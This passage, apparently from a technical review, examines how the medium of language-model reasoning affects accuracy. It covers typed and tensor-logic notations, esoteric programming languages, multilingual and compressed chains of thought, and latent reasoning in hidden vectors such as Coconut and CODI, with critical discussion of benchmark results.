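These studies bear only indirectly on the choice of medium, because the steps inside a JSON form are still sentences and equations. The comparison is between plain prose and prose in labelled fields. The studies do show that an awkward notation can lower a model's accuracy without removing any information, and that the size of the drop varies greatly between models. They also cast some doubt on the size of the interpreter's advantage in the experiment by Tong and colleagues. All of its conditions required JSON output,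 and its six models included Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini. The JSON requirement may have lowered their scores when they reasoned for themselves, but it would not have affected how well Python ran their code.

### Typed steps and tensor equations

Some researchers want a notation that makes reasoning checkable. *Typed Chain-of-Thought* (Perrier, 2025) starts from the Curry–Howard correspondence between logic and programming, in which a proposition corresponds to a type and a proof of the proposition corresponds to a program of that type. A type is a category of data, such as whole numbers or dollar amounts, and a type checker rejects any step that combines types incorrectly.

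Perrier prompted GPT-5 to write each step under a named rule, such as "Compute-Add: 6 + 7 = 13", and to give quantities units. In the baker's problem, multiplying 9 boxes by $7 per box to get $63 passes the unit check, but adding $63 to 6 rolls fails because the units differ. A program then links the accepted steps into a graph and checks that a path leads from the numbers in the question to the answer. These checks catch only some mistakes. For example, a solution that charged for ten boxes instead of nine would have consistent units but the wrong total.

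Perrier sampled three solutions for each of 199 GSM8K problems, discarded those that failed the checks and took the most common remaining answer. Accuracy was 69.8%, or 54.3% with stricter checks, compared with 19.6% for a baseline that gave answers without writing any steps. Much of the 50-point gain may come from writing steps rather than from types, since PaLM gained 39 points on GSM8K in 2022 just by writing prose before its answers.

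The checks do seem useful as a filter. Solutions that passed the looser version were right 87.2% of the time, compared with 40.9% for those that failed. The method gave no answer when none of a problem's solutions passed, which happened on about 30% of problems. The totals suggest that these problems were counted as wrong, in which case the method was right on nearly every problem it answered.

Other systems get this benefit while the model still reasons in prose, so the best notation for checking reasoning may not be the best one for doing it. *VeriCoT* translates each written step into first-order logic so that an automated solver can check whether it follows. *VeryTrace* translates whole traces into a small language that a computer can compile, check and help repair.

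Domingos (2025), in *Tensor Logic*, makes a more ambitious proposal, a programming language meant to cover both logical rules and neural networks. A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions, and every statement in the language is an equation between tensors. The idea rests on an equivalence between logical rules and sums of products. Take the rule that x is z's aunt if x is the sister of some y who is a parent of z. Let S(x, y) be 1 if x is y's sister and 0 otherwise, and define P for parents and A for aunts in the same way. Then

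A(x, z) = H(Σ S(x, y) × P(y, z))

where the sum runs over every person y, and H turns any positive number into 1 and leaves 0 as it is. If Ann is Bea's sister and Bea is Carl's parent, the term for Bea is 1 × 1, the other terms are 0, and A(Ann, Carl) is 1. The graph search by Zhu and colleagues has the same pattern, because it also adds up products and then applies a threshold. Domingos proposes going beyond exact zeros and ones, so that similar objects have similar vectors and a program can apply its rules to those vectors while remaining logically reliable.

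If a language model reasoned in tensor logic, people could read the equations but mostly not the contents of the tensors, so the medium would fall between notation and vectors. The experiments so far have not tested this use. *Implementing Tensor Logic* (2026) confirmed that the equations reproduce logical inference exactly on one task, then used the method to predict missing links in FB15k-237, a database of facts. The method scored 0.307 on a measure that is 1 when the right answer always comes first and 0.5 when it always comes second. That experiment tested inference over stored facts, and no language model had to keep its intermediate results in tensor equations. Perrier's notation has come closer to such a test because GPT-5 wrote its steps in it, but the reported gain is over writing no steps, rather than over writing them in prose.

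### Is it the structure of code or the amount of it?

When code helps, the reason might be its structure, which gives each line one exact meaning, or it might be that models have read so much of it. Researchers can test these explanations separately with rare programming languages, which are as exact as Python but hardly appear in training data.

Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 programming problems for *EsoLang-Bench* and tested five leading models on them in Python, JavaScript and five esoteric languages, which programmers invented largely as jokes or puzzles. Two of these are Brainfuck, which has only eight commands, and Whitespace, whose programs consist entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks. All five esoteric languages can express any computation that Python can. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. For each esoteric language, the table gives the best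 score any model achieved with any of five prompting methods, and the number of GitHub projects tagged with that language.

| Language | Tagged projects | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

In the esoteric languages, models solved only problems among the easiest 20. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 points on average. An earlier version of *EsoLang-Bench* reports that agents did two to three times better when they could run their programs and read the interpreter's feedback, but their scores were still far below those in Python.

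Exact structure is not enough. Scarcity may not explain the failure, because these languages are also hard by design. Adding two numbers takes one symbol in Python, but a Brainfuck program has to repeatedly lower one number by 1 and raise the other by 1 until the first reaches zero. Good human programmers would struggle too. The scores also don't closely follow the number of tagged projects. Befunge-98 has fewer than Whitespace but the highest score of the five.

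Sharma and Chopra reply that difficulty can't be the whole explanation, since AI systems now solve olympiad mathematics. But olympiad problems use a convenient notation, so solving them differs from solving easy problems in an inconvenient one. Their better evidence is an earlier test, by other researchers, of Pyth, a terse language derived from Python. Worked examples raised accuracy in Pyth from 16.7% to 30.8%, presumably because the models could use what they had learned about Python. Programs in another language, Shakespeare, look like play scripts and use English words that every model has learned, but they follow their own rules. Models often broke these rules by letting characters speak before introducing them, so the familiar vocabulary helped little when its usage was unfamiliar.

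The benchmark also tests whether models can write programs, not whether they can reason in them. A program has to work for inputs the model hasn't seen, whereas intermediate results only have to serve the problem at hand. A model can also plan a Brainfuck program in English first. We therefore can't infer from a poor score how well a rare notation could hold a model's state. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that to prove scarcity is the cause, researchers would have to train models on different amounts of an artificial language of ordinary difficulty. To settle the question about reasoning, those models would also have to keep their intermediate results in that language.

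## Does it matter which human language is used, or how tersely?

Human languages are a fairer test of familiarity than esoteric programming languages. People can do arithmetic as naturally in Swahili as in English, so neither is hard in the way Brainfuck is, but models are trained on far more English. The choice of language should matter little if sentences work well for reasoning because they are natural language. If they work well because they are familiar from training, accuracy should be lower in languages that are rare in the training data, and training in those languages should raise it.

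### Reading the question and reasoning about it

A model may fail on a Swahili problem because it misread the question, and such a failure isn't evidence about Swahili as a medium for reasoning. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (Kang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. The main model studied, Qwen3-4B, reasoned mostly in English whatever the language of the question. On a set of easy mathematics problems, it got 96.5% right when the questions were in English and 29.3% when they were in Swahili. When the researchers put a correct English translation of the question at the start of the model's reasoning, the Swahili score rose to 88.0%.

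*When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of the reasoning language by varying it while keeping the question the same. The researchers started the model's reasoning with a sentence in the chosen language, such as "By request, I will start thinking in French." When simply instructed to use a language, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output did so in only 46% of its attempts at AIME competition problems. Adding the sentence raised that to 98% but lowered accuracy from 25.5% to 17.0%. On MGSM, a translated set of grade-school problems that are easier and need shorter reasoning, accuracy rose slightly, from 70.2% to 71.7%.

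Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025), in *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, compared models with different pretraining. They fine-tuned each model on the same 20,000 English reasoning texts, then gave it MATH-500 problems in other languages and had it reason either in English or in the language of the question. Qwen2.5-7B's pretraining text covered 29 languages and Qwen3-8B's covered 119. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

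| Language of question | Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning in English | Qwen2.5-7B, same language | Qwen3-8B, reasoning in English | Qwen3-8B, same language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 89.6 | 67.2 | 94.4 | 89.2 |
| Chinese | 89.6 | 76.2 | 96.0 | 70.6 |
| Japanese | 87.0 | 33.4 | 93.2 | 77.6 |
| Thai | 87.0 | 28.6 | 91.6 | 77.4 |
| Telugu | 74.2 | 9.4 | 90.2 | 30.0 |
| Swahili | 50.4 | 0.2 | 71.4 | 21.2 |

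Qwen2.5-7B could understand Thai questions, since it answered 87% of them when it reasoned in English, but it answered only 29% when it reasoned in Thai. The loss was much smaller for Qwen3-8B, and smallest in French. This is roughly what we would expect if models reason better in more familiar languages, although Qwen3-8B was also trained on twice as much text overall, and its reasoning in Chinese was no better.

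### How much of the loss goes away with training?

All the reasoning texts in that fine-tuning were in English, so the models had not recently been trained on long reasoning in any other language. Barua and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 reasoning texts translated into each language. In Telugu, its accuracy on AIME problems rose from 3.3% to 15.3%. In French, where it was already competent, training on 1,000 French texts gave slightly lower accuracy than training on 20,000 English ones (29.0% against 31.0%).

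In *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026) used far more training data. For each of five languages, they trained two copies of Qwen3-8B's base model on about 10 billion tokens. Both copies learned from questions and answers in that language, but one learned to reason in it and the other in English. The average below covers five sets of problems in mathematics, science, general knowledge and code.

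| Language | Average, same-language reasoning | Average, English reasoning | AIME, same language | AIME, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 72.4 | 75.0 | 55.7 | 62.8 |
| German | 72.6 | 75.7 | 54.6 | 62.1 |
| Spanish | 72.4 | 74.3 | 56.1 | 61.3 |
| Chinese | 70.8 | 73.9 | 53.9 | 59.1 |
| Swahili | 67.0 | 70.5 | 47.7 | 59.7 |

With equal training, reasoning in English scored only 1.9 to 3.5 points higher on average, though 12 points higher on AIME problems in Swahili. On grade-school mathematics, the copy trained to reason in Swahili scored higher (93.2%) than the copy trained to reason in English (89.7%). The remaining gap may overstate the advantage of English, because the researchers machine-translated the reasoning texts for the other languages, and translation errors harm only the copies trained on them.

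Understanding the question still mattered after this training. The copy that reasoned in Swahili averaged 67.0% on Swahili questions and 72.4% on the same questions in English, although its fine-tuning had included no English. Reading Swahili therefore lowered its score more than reasoning in Swahili did.

Reinforcement learning gives similar results. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine small models in 11 languages, with an extra reward for reasoning either in English or in the language of the prompt. Reasoning in English scored 1.3 to 4.1 points higher on average, depending on the model, and the gap was larger for prompts in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili. They could reward a language only if the model already used it in at least 2.5% of its attempts, so the comparison leaves out some pairings of a model with a language it rarely used.

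In *ReasonXL*, Gurgurov, Röhr and colleagues (2026) trained two models to reason in German, French, Italian or Spanish instead of English. For OpenThinker3-7B in German, the average score fell from 59.9% to 42.6% after supervised training on German reasoning, then recovered to 60.7% after reinforcement learning. In French, it fell from 67.9% to 45.4% and recovered only to 58.7%. The original models got no additional training in English, so the German result doesn't show that German is as good as English after equal training.

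There is also direct evidence for the effect of pretraining. In *Show Your Work in Swahili*, Lundin, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve grade-school problems by reasoning in Swahili. Qwen3-14B reached 65.6%, while a version with further pretraining on 20 African languages reached 79.2%.

Most of these models are small, and the choice of language may matter less for larger ones. *DeepSEA* (2026), a set of tests for Southeast Asian languages, found that reasoning in English worked as well as or better than reasoning in the language of the question, but a frontier model scored almost the same either way on MGSM. MGSM's grade-school math problems are easy for such a model, so a gap might still appear on harder problems.

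### Is the advantage in the words or in the network?

Reasoning in English could score higher because English text is a better record for the model to read back, or because the network computes better after learning to reason in English. Lasbordes and colleagues took the model that reasoned in French and replaced ten of its middle layers with the same layers from a model trained to reason in English. It still wrote its reasoning in French, but its average score rose from 72.4% to 74.7%, close to the 75.0% of the copy that reasoned in English. Layers from the German or Chinese model brought no such improvement.

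So French sentences could carry the state almost as well as English ones, once the layers that processed them had learned from English reasoning. The same swap closed 60% of the gap in Swahili but only 27% in Chinese. *When Less Language is More* (2025) reports that removing language-specific signals from a model's hidden vectors improved its reasoning in many languages. Both results suggest that much of the computation in the middle of the network doesn't depend on which language the model is writing in.

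The written form still makes some difference to models without this training. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gave models reasoning texts written in Swahili or Telugu, either in the original or translated into English. The models usually answered more accurately with the translations. The more likely reason is that they had much more practice using English reasoning, though translation can also make a muddled text clearer.

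### Reasoning in two languages at once

DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed languages, so mixing might be useful to a model. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested this with QwQ-32B-Preview, which often mixes Chinese and English. Restricting the model to Chinese lowered its accuracy on Chinese versions of MATH-500 problems by 5.6 points, but raised it on fill-in-the-blank problems from China's college entrance examination.

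The loss on MATH-500 doesn't prove that a mixture is a better medium. The restriction blocks the token the model was about to write and forces it to continue with one to which it gave a lower probability, which could reduce accuracy even if Chinese alone would have been enough. A restriction can also help. In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) tested questions in 15 languages and found that accuracy improved notably when they forced models to reason in Latin or Chinese script, the scripts of the languages that models perform best in.

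Training a model to mix languages avoids the problem of interrupting it. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) describes training data for Korean questions in which names, quotations and key terms stay in Korean and the rest of the reasoning is in English. Models trained on this data did better in most cases than models trained to reason only in Korean or only in English. Mixing has an obvious use here, since the model never has to translate a term whose exact meaning matters. In *ExpLang* (2026), models that could choose their reasoning language during reinforcement learning gained more accuracy than models trained only in English. That benefit may come from trying a wider range of solutions during training, and it doesn't require mixing languages within a single text.

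### How short can the reasoning be?

Changing the language also changes the length of the reasoning. In *EfficientXLang*, Ahuja, Vaddamanu and Patra (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 English questions and asked it to reason in one of eight languages. They counted a problem as solved if any of four attempts reached the right answer in the requested language. On MATH-500, the model solved 77% in every language, but used 33% fewer tokens in Spanish and 38% fewer in Korean than in English. The identical scores are suspicious and may reflect a limit in how the researchers marked the answers. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, the model solved 81% when reasoning in English, using about 8,000 tokens on average. It solved 79% in Spanish with 37% fewer tokens, and 61% in Korean with 48% fewer.

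The texts stayed shorter after translation into English, so the savings didn't come only from how the vocabulary splits words. The model was apparently leaving things out, with little or no loss of accuracy on the easier problems. But other languages don't always save tokens. In *mmPISA-bench* (2026), a Claude model cost 2.22 times as much to run on Thai questions as on English ones, and scored 5.1 points lower.

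One can also ask for brevity directly. *Chain of Draft* (2025) proposes prompting a model to write only minimal notes, as people do when they solve a problem on paper, with a limit of about five words per step. For the baker with 96 rolls, a draft might be

9 boxes, 6 loose
$63 + $3
$66

According to *Chain of Draft for Software Engineering* (2025), which applies the method to code, drafts matched the accuracy of full reasoning with as little as 7.6% of the tokens. The original tests covered arithmetic, common sense and symbol puzzles, which all have short solutions. Still, the model wrote only the draft before its answer, so it didn't need the missing sentences as a record.

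Developers can also train a model to write less. In *TokenSkip* (2025), the model learns from reasoning texts with the less important tokens removed, and the user sets what fraction of the usual length it should write. Results with this kind of training vary. *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports one setting with a target of 90% of the original length. Qwen2.5-7B shortened its mathematical reasoning from 507 tokens to 464, and its accuracy fell from 53.1% to 50.6%. Llama-3.1-8B lost only 0.2 points, but it barely shortened its reasoning, from 528 tokens to 522.

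Cutting the wrong tokens can keep a model from solving a problem. *Not All Tokens Are What You Need In Thinking* (2025) shows a case in which a model trained with TokenSkip left out tokens it needed and went into a loop instead of reaching a solution.

### Which words can go?

To shorten a text automatically, a program needs a score for each token. A common one is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token based on the preceding tokens. The program keeps tokens with high scores, because they were hard to predict, and deletes the rest. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) includes this score among the methods it compares.

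In reasoning text, this can delete the wrong words. After "63 + 3 =", a good model gives 66 a probability near 1, so the score is near 0 and the program deletes the result. The next sentence could equally well have begun with "So", "Then" or "Now", so whichever word the model picked gets a higher score and is more likely to be kept.

*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that keeping only the numbers in a reasoning text, about 10% to 20% of its tokens, almost restored a model's full accuracy on MATH-500. Keeping other predictable tokens instead gave lower accuracy than keeping a random selection. On non-numerical tasks, numbers were no more useful than random tokens.

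However, the researchers got this result by giving the remaining tokens the hidden vectors they had in the full text. When the model first wrote 63, attention could add information from the words "the boxes bring in" to the vector at 63, so that vector may still record what the number refers to after those words are deleted. The result shows that the model can do without the words once it has processed them, but not that it never needed to write them.

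Names and operators are probably worth keeping too, because they connect the numbers to the problem. Stock phrases are easier to cut. *Shorthand for Thought* (2026) observes that once a model has started to write "Let me reconsider", the remaining words carry almost no information, and proposes merging such phrases into single tokens. The whole phrase may still be useful, because it marks a change of plan. Researchers disagree about logical connectives. *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* counts "if", "since" and "therefore" among the tokens that connect the steps of an argument. Deleting "if" can make an assumption read as a fact, though "therefore" can often be cut without harm.

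Much of ordinary prose therefore seems unnecessary for keeping track of a computation's state, at least in arithmetic, while a familiar form seems to help. These findings are compatible because short notes are also familiar. Training data contains plenty of worked solutions that consist of a few labels and numbers, but very little text with words missing at random. This may be why drafts work well, while the model trained on Claude's scratchpads with 20% of the words randomly removed did much worse.

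More pretraining in a language doesn't always make a model reason better in it. Barua and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B with further pretraining on more than a trillion tokens of mathematics in English and Chinese. After the same fine-tuning on English reasoning, it scored 39.8% on MATH-500 when reasoning in Chinese, compared with 76.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. Its English score was slightly higher than Qwen2.5-7B's. Familiarity with mathematics in a language is apparently not enough for a model to reason well in it. The large gain in Telugu from 1,000 examples suggests that models also need to be trained to write long reasoning in that language.

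## How well do models reason when hidden vectors replace the words?

Short notes can replace most of the sentences in a worked solution. Latent reasoning goes further by replacing all the reasoning tokens with hidden vectors, so the model returns to words only for the answer. On grade-school arithmetic, the best of these designs performs nearly as well as models that write out equations, and it uses fewer than half as many steps. Latent reasoning has outperformed written reasoning on a set of logic questions, but the vectors seem to have contributed almost nothing to that result.

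### Feeding a vector back in

When a model writes ordinary text, the next pass receives only the input vector of the chosen token. The input vector for "six" is the same whether the model gave that word a probability of 99% or 40%. Latent reasoning skips the choice. Let h be the top vector at one position and E(x) the input vector of token x. Then the two methods differ only in what enters at the next position:

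written reasoning: next input = E(x), where x is the chosen token

latent reasoning: next input = h

A marker after the question starts the latent reasoning. In most of the experiments below, the program then feeds the vector back six times, and a second marker makes the model answer in words. Each vector takes one forward pass, as a token does. Unlike a filler dot, it can carry a result from the network's last layer back to its first.

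The methods Coconut, CODI, SIM-CoT and CoLaR all use written solutions to train a model to reason with hidden vectors instead of words. Suppose a training problem is to find how long Carmen spent on three crosswords and eight sudokus, if each crossword took her 10 minutes and each sudoku took 5. The written solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70.

Coconut's staged training replaces these equations with vectors one at a time, starting with the first. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) states that the model learns only to predict the remaining text, so the training doesn't specify what a vector should contain.

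CODI trains one network in a single stage, both to write the equations and, separately, to answer after six vectors. The training also penalises differences between the two modes' hidden vectors at the end of the reasoning, so the vector mode learns to finish in the same state as the written mode. CODI passes each vector through a small extra network before feeding it back.

SIM-CoT adds a decoder to Coconut or CODI during training, which has to reconstruct each written step from the corresponding vector. CoLaR splits the written solution into groups of tokens, averages the vectors in each group, and trains the model to predict those averages. Cui and colleagues call SIM-CoT and CoLaR strongly supervised, and Coconut and CODI weakly supervised because the written steps shape their vectors only indirectly.

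### Close on arithmetic, ahead on logic

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained Coconut and CODI versions of Llama-3.2-1B and compared them with versions that wrote out their steps and versions that answered immediately. They used two datasets. GSM8K-Aug has about 386,000 training problems in the style of GSM8K, with solutions of one to eight equations. ProsQA questions list invented facts such as "Every bompus is a wumpus" and ask which of two categories someone belongs to. Finding the answer requires chaining three to six facts, and guessing gets half the questions right. The step counts are averages per question and include the answer.

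| Method | GSM8K-Aug, % correct | Steps | ProsQA, % correct | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 30.1 | 4.2 | 87.8 | 8.6 |
| Written steps | 59.4 | 29.7 | 95.2 | 42.6 |
| Coconut | 35.7 | 10.2 | 97.6 | 14.7 |
| CODI | 56.0 | 13.2 | 99.0 | 17.7 |

On arithmetic, CODI scored within 3.4 points of the model that wrote out its steps. Coconut scored only a little higher than answering without reasoning, and well below the 45.3% that CODI's developers had reported for Coconut with the same model. With GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, CODI scored 42.2% and the model that wrote out its steps scored 41.6%. However, that CODI model was the one its developers had released, and their recipe uses 40 passes over the training data, compared with 25 for the model that wrote out its steps.

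The written solutions in GSM8K-Aug are bare equations, so the arithmetic scores compare vectors with equations and are weak evidence about sentences. Cui and colleagues also trained Coconut with GPT-2 on a version of the data with solutions written in sentences. It scored 24.9%, compared with 34.1% when the solutions were equations. Sentences spread each calculation over more tokens, which may make the calculation harder to compress into a vector.

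### Why the ProsQA lead is misleading

If the vectors explain the lead on ProsQA, removing them should lower the score. Dilgren and Wiegreffe inserted the end marker early, after zero to five vectors, and recorded when the answer stopped changing. On ProsQA, Llama's answers were almost always final before the first vector. The Coconut version needed 0.0% of its vectors on average and the CODI version 0.7%, while the version with written steps needed 75% of them. On GSM8K-Aug, the Coconut version needed 23% of its vectors, the CODI version 38%, and the version with written steps 91% of its steps.

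The Coconut and CODI models were therefore in effect answering ProsQA questions immediately, yet they did better than the no-reasoning model, which was trained to do that. This is probably because the no-reasoning model was trained only on questions and answers, while the other two were also trained on written chains of facts.

To give every method the same training data, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained each model to answer immediately, after written steps or after vectors, depending on a marker. Llama then no longer scored higher on ProsQA with vectors than when it answered immediately. With Coconut's training, it scored 99.8% both ways and 98.4% with written steps. With CODI's training, it scored 96.8% when it answered immediately, 96.4% with vectors and 94.8% with written steps.

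Written chains seem to help on ProsQA by showing the network, during training, which facts connect to which. The maze experiments of Valmeekam and colleagues raised the same possibility for search traces. After training on the chains, the network may be able to follow all the links in a single pass. Zhu and colleagues' construction for searching a graph with vectors has two layers, and Llama-3.2-1B has 16, which may be enough for three to six links. If so, the problems are too short to test whether vectors are a better medium than words.

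Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) found much the same with a different control in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*. They trained GPT-2 in Coconut's stages but used learned pause tokens in place of the hidden vectors, so the network's top-layer output could not be fed back in at the bottom. This model scored 95.4% on ProsQA, compared with 98.0% for Coconut and 79.0% for a model that wrote out its steps. With Llama-3.2-1B, the pause-token model scored 99.8% and Coconut 99.6%. Coconut's training helped a great deal, but feeding the vectors back added at most 2.6 points.

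### What the vectors contribute to arithmetic

Arithmetic is a better test because the vectors do affect the answers. Cui and colleagues found that CODI with Llama still got around 30% of GSM8K problems right with no vectors. They then kept the vectors but added random noise, more than 100 times as large as the vectors, just before the answer. For the written version, they added the noise to the last token of the reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with Llama-3.2-1B.

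| Method | GSM8K | GSM8K with noise | ProsQA | ProsQA with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 37.0 | 20.6 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| CODI | 55.6 | 27.5 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| SIM-CoT | 56.0 | 10.1 | 100.0 | 97.6 |
| CoLaR | 25.2 | 3.3 | 98.2 | 60.9 |
| Written steps | 61.7 | 0.0 | 90.6 | 0.4 |

Cui and colleagues conclude that latent models take shortcuts from the question to the answer, while written reasoning depends on its steps. The latent models do seem to take shortcuts, at least on ProsQA. The result for written reasoning is less informative than it seems, because a model that ignored its reasoning and guessed would get half the ProsQA questions right. A score of 0.4% therefore means that the noise stopped the model from giving a sensible answer at all. The same thing may have happened on GSM8K to the latent models SIM-CoT and CoLaR, which fell well below what a model can score there without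 reasoning.

CoLaR depends on its vectors more than the others do. Without them, it got almost nothing right on GSM8K and about half right on ProsQA. But even with them, it scored 25.2% on GSM8K, lower than the 30.1% that Dilgren and Wiegreffe's model got without reasoning, so making a model rely on its vectors doesn't necessarily make it good at arithmetic.

Removing the vectors can also exaggerate their importance, because the model wasn't trained to work without them. When Aswal and colleagues removed the pause tokens from their Llama model, its GSM8K score fell from 26.8% to 3.9%. Those tokens carried no information from the model's top layer back to its bottom layer, and a model trained to answer immediately scores far higher than 3.9%. The same cause may explain some of the drop when the vectors were removed from Coconut, which fell from 33.2% to 12.1%, and from CODI, which fell from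 44.6% to 23.5%.

One model, a GPT-2 version of Coconut whose training mixed in examples from other stages, improved from 30.8% to 39.1% when its vectors were removed. Those examples would have included solutions written out in full, so without vectors the model may have written out its steps. Cui and colleagues saw a similar model do this when they gave it fewer vectors than usual.

Aswal and colleagues used a stronger causal test. They ran a model on one problem, replaced the question with another, and then restored parts of the original computation, such as the vectors or the question, to see which brought back the original output. For GPT-2 versions of Coconut and CODI on arithmetic, restoring all the vectors worked better than restoring the question. With Llama, this was true only of CODI. On ProsQA, restoring the vectors had no effect with GPT-2 and almost none with Llama.

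### The same network with and without vectors

CODI looks weaker on arithmetic in the comparison with equal training data than in the replication. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained one Llama model to answer in all three ways. It scored 36.1% on GSM8K-Aug when answering immediately, 33.7% after vectors and 53.6% after written steps, so by that measure the vectors did not help. But 33.7% is also 22 points below the score of the CODI model they had trained separately, so learning three modes at once probably interfered with the vectors. With GPT-2, the vectors did help, raising the score from 27.8% to 33.7%, compared with 37.2% for written steps.

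Vectors did better in an earlier experiment, from 2025, which used GSM8K and common-sense questions to train a similar Llama model to answer immediately, after using vectors or after writing out steps. On GSM8K, the model scored 36.7% when it answered immediately, 41.6% after vectors and 42.1% after written steps. On MultiArith, an easier set of word problems, the scores were 67.8%, 83.3% and 80.4%. The MultiArith result may be the best for vectors in any of these comparisons, because the same network with the same training data gained over 15 points by using them and did at least as well as when it wrote. On the common-sense questions, neither vectors nor writing improved on an immediate answer.

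The same experiment showed what individual vectors contained. In one problem, a team of three people recruits five more, and then each member recruits another two. The steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24. The logit lens, which converts a vector into probabilities for the next token, showed 8 at the third vector and 16 at the fifth.

To check that the model used these values, the experimenters replaced the vectors with averages of vectors from other problems. Accuracy stayed the same if those problems had the same intermediate value and fell if they had a different one. When the experimenters changed only the value in the fifth vector, the model gave the answer that follows from the new value much more often than when they inserted a random vector, but still not very often. They also blurred the numbers in the question until the model got almost every answer wrong. Putting the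 vectors back in raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% normally. Vectors from other problems worked equally well if they held the same intermediate values.

Hidden vectors can carry the state of a calculation from one step to the next, at least in a small model on problems that all need the same three steps. The model can also work out part of the answer directly from the question.

Vector models are more efficient than models that write out their steps, but they may also be more fragile. In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) put five tokens chosen to mislead the model in front of each GSM8K question. Accuracy fell from 56.0% to 3.9% for CODI, a vector model, and from 40.7% to 25.3% for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which wrote out its steps.

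### Do the vectors explore several paths at once?

Much of the interest in Coconut comes from the idea that a vector can hold several possible next steps, as it does in Zhu and colleagues' proof. Coconut's developers reported signs that the model searches this way. On ProsQA, it first assigned high probabilities to several candidate categories, then concentrated the probability on those leading to the right answer.

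Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in their pause-token model, which had no vectors to search with. When they kept the vectors but mixed the training stages, GPT-2 showed the opposite pattern. The probabilities seem to reflect the order of the model's training examples more than any search.

Cui and colleagues looked for parallel search in arithmetic, using an improved version of Coconut that kept examples from earlier stages in the training data. This change alone raised GPT-2's score on GSM8K-Aug from 34.1% to 41.1%, close to the 43.6% it gets with written steps. They had the model do its first one to five steps in vectors and write the rest, sampling 100 continuations for each problem. For comparison, they fixed the first steps in text and sampled what came next.

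After one step in vectors, the 100 continuations contained 18.8 different next steps on average, compared with 3.7 after one written step. At least one of the 100 final answers was correct for 82.3% of problems with vectors and 62.2% with text. But the most common answer was no more accurate with vectors. After one step, it was correct for 44% of problems with either method, and after five steps, it was correct for 39.4% with vectors and 43.6% with text.

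The number of different next steps peaked at 20.4 after two vector steps and fell to 15.8 after five. Cui and colleagues argue that a breadth-first search, which follows every branch at once, would have kept adding possibilities. They are right, but a good search would drop bad branches, so a falling count doesn't rule out search.

A better reason for doubt is that variety can also come from imprecision. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe examined a Coconut model's vectors for the problem about Carmen's puzzles, the most likely token at one vector was 30, the correct result of 10 × 3, but −20, 20 and 300 were also among the top ten. These look like inexact results of the same calculation, not different ways of solving the problem. Sampling from such a vector would produce many different continuations even if the model were using only one method.

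Cui and colleagues also see a trade-off, in which strong supervision makes models use their vectors but leaves less variety in them. The trade-off may be real, but the evidence for it comes mainly from one method, CoLaR, with one small model, GPT-2. In that setting, 100 samples of the final answer contained only 3.2 different answers on average for CoLaR, compared with 15.8 for the improved Coconut. Other results fit less well. SIM-CoT is also strongly supervised, but it gave 13.6 different answers, slightly more than CODI's 13.0. With Llama, CoLaR gave 7.6, also more than CODI's 6.4.

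### Turning vectors back into words

A latent model that solves problems correctly might follow the same steps as a person or use a different method. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested this by taking the ten most likely tokens at each vector and searching them for a complete written solution. Each result had to appear after the numbers used to compute it. In the problem about Carmen's puzzles, 3 and 10 appeared at one vector and 30 at the next. Then came 5 and 8, followed by 40, and finally 70.

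A search of the hidden vectors found a correct solution for 65% to 93% of the GSM8K-Aug problems that the models answered correctly, depending on the model. The search could also use numbers from the question. When every number had to come from the vectors, the figure was still 65% for Coconut with GPT-2, but only 8% to 17% for the other three models. Those models apparently kept intermediate results in their vectors and got the original numbers from the question, which attention lets them do at any time.

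The search rarely found solutions by accident. Even the best of five solutions taken at random from other problems was found only 2% to 8% of the time. This control is somewhat lenient because solutions to other problems mostly use different numbers. Wrong solutions built from the numbers in the same question would be a harder test. When the model's answer was wrong, the search still found a correct solution 24% to 36% of the time.

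Their second test doesn't require the solution in advance. They guess which calculation a vector represents, change one of the numbers in the question, and check whether the vector's most likely number changes to match. For example, if Carmen solved four crosswords instead of three, 30 should become 40. They ran the test on 460 suitable problems, making three such changes for each step. For Coconut with GPT-2, it recovered a full chain of steps for 93% of correct answers if at least one change per step had to work, and for 67% if all three did. The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers. Coconut with Llama was much harder to read, with results up to 49 points lower than with GPT-2.

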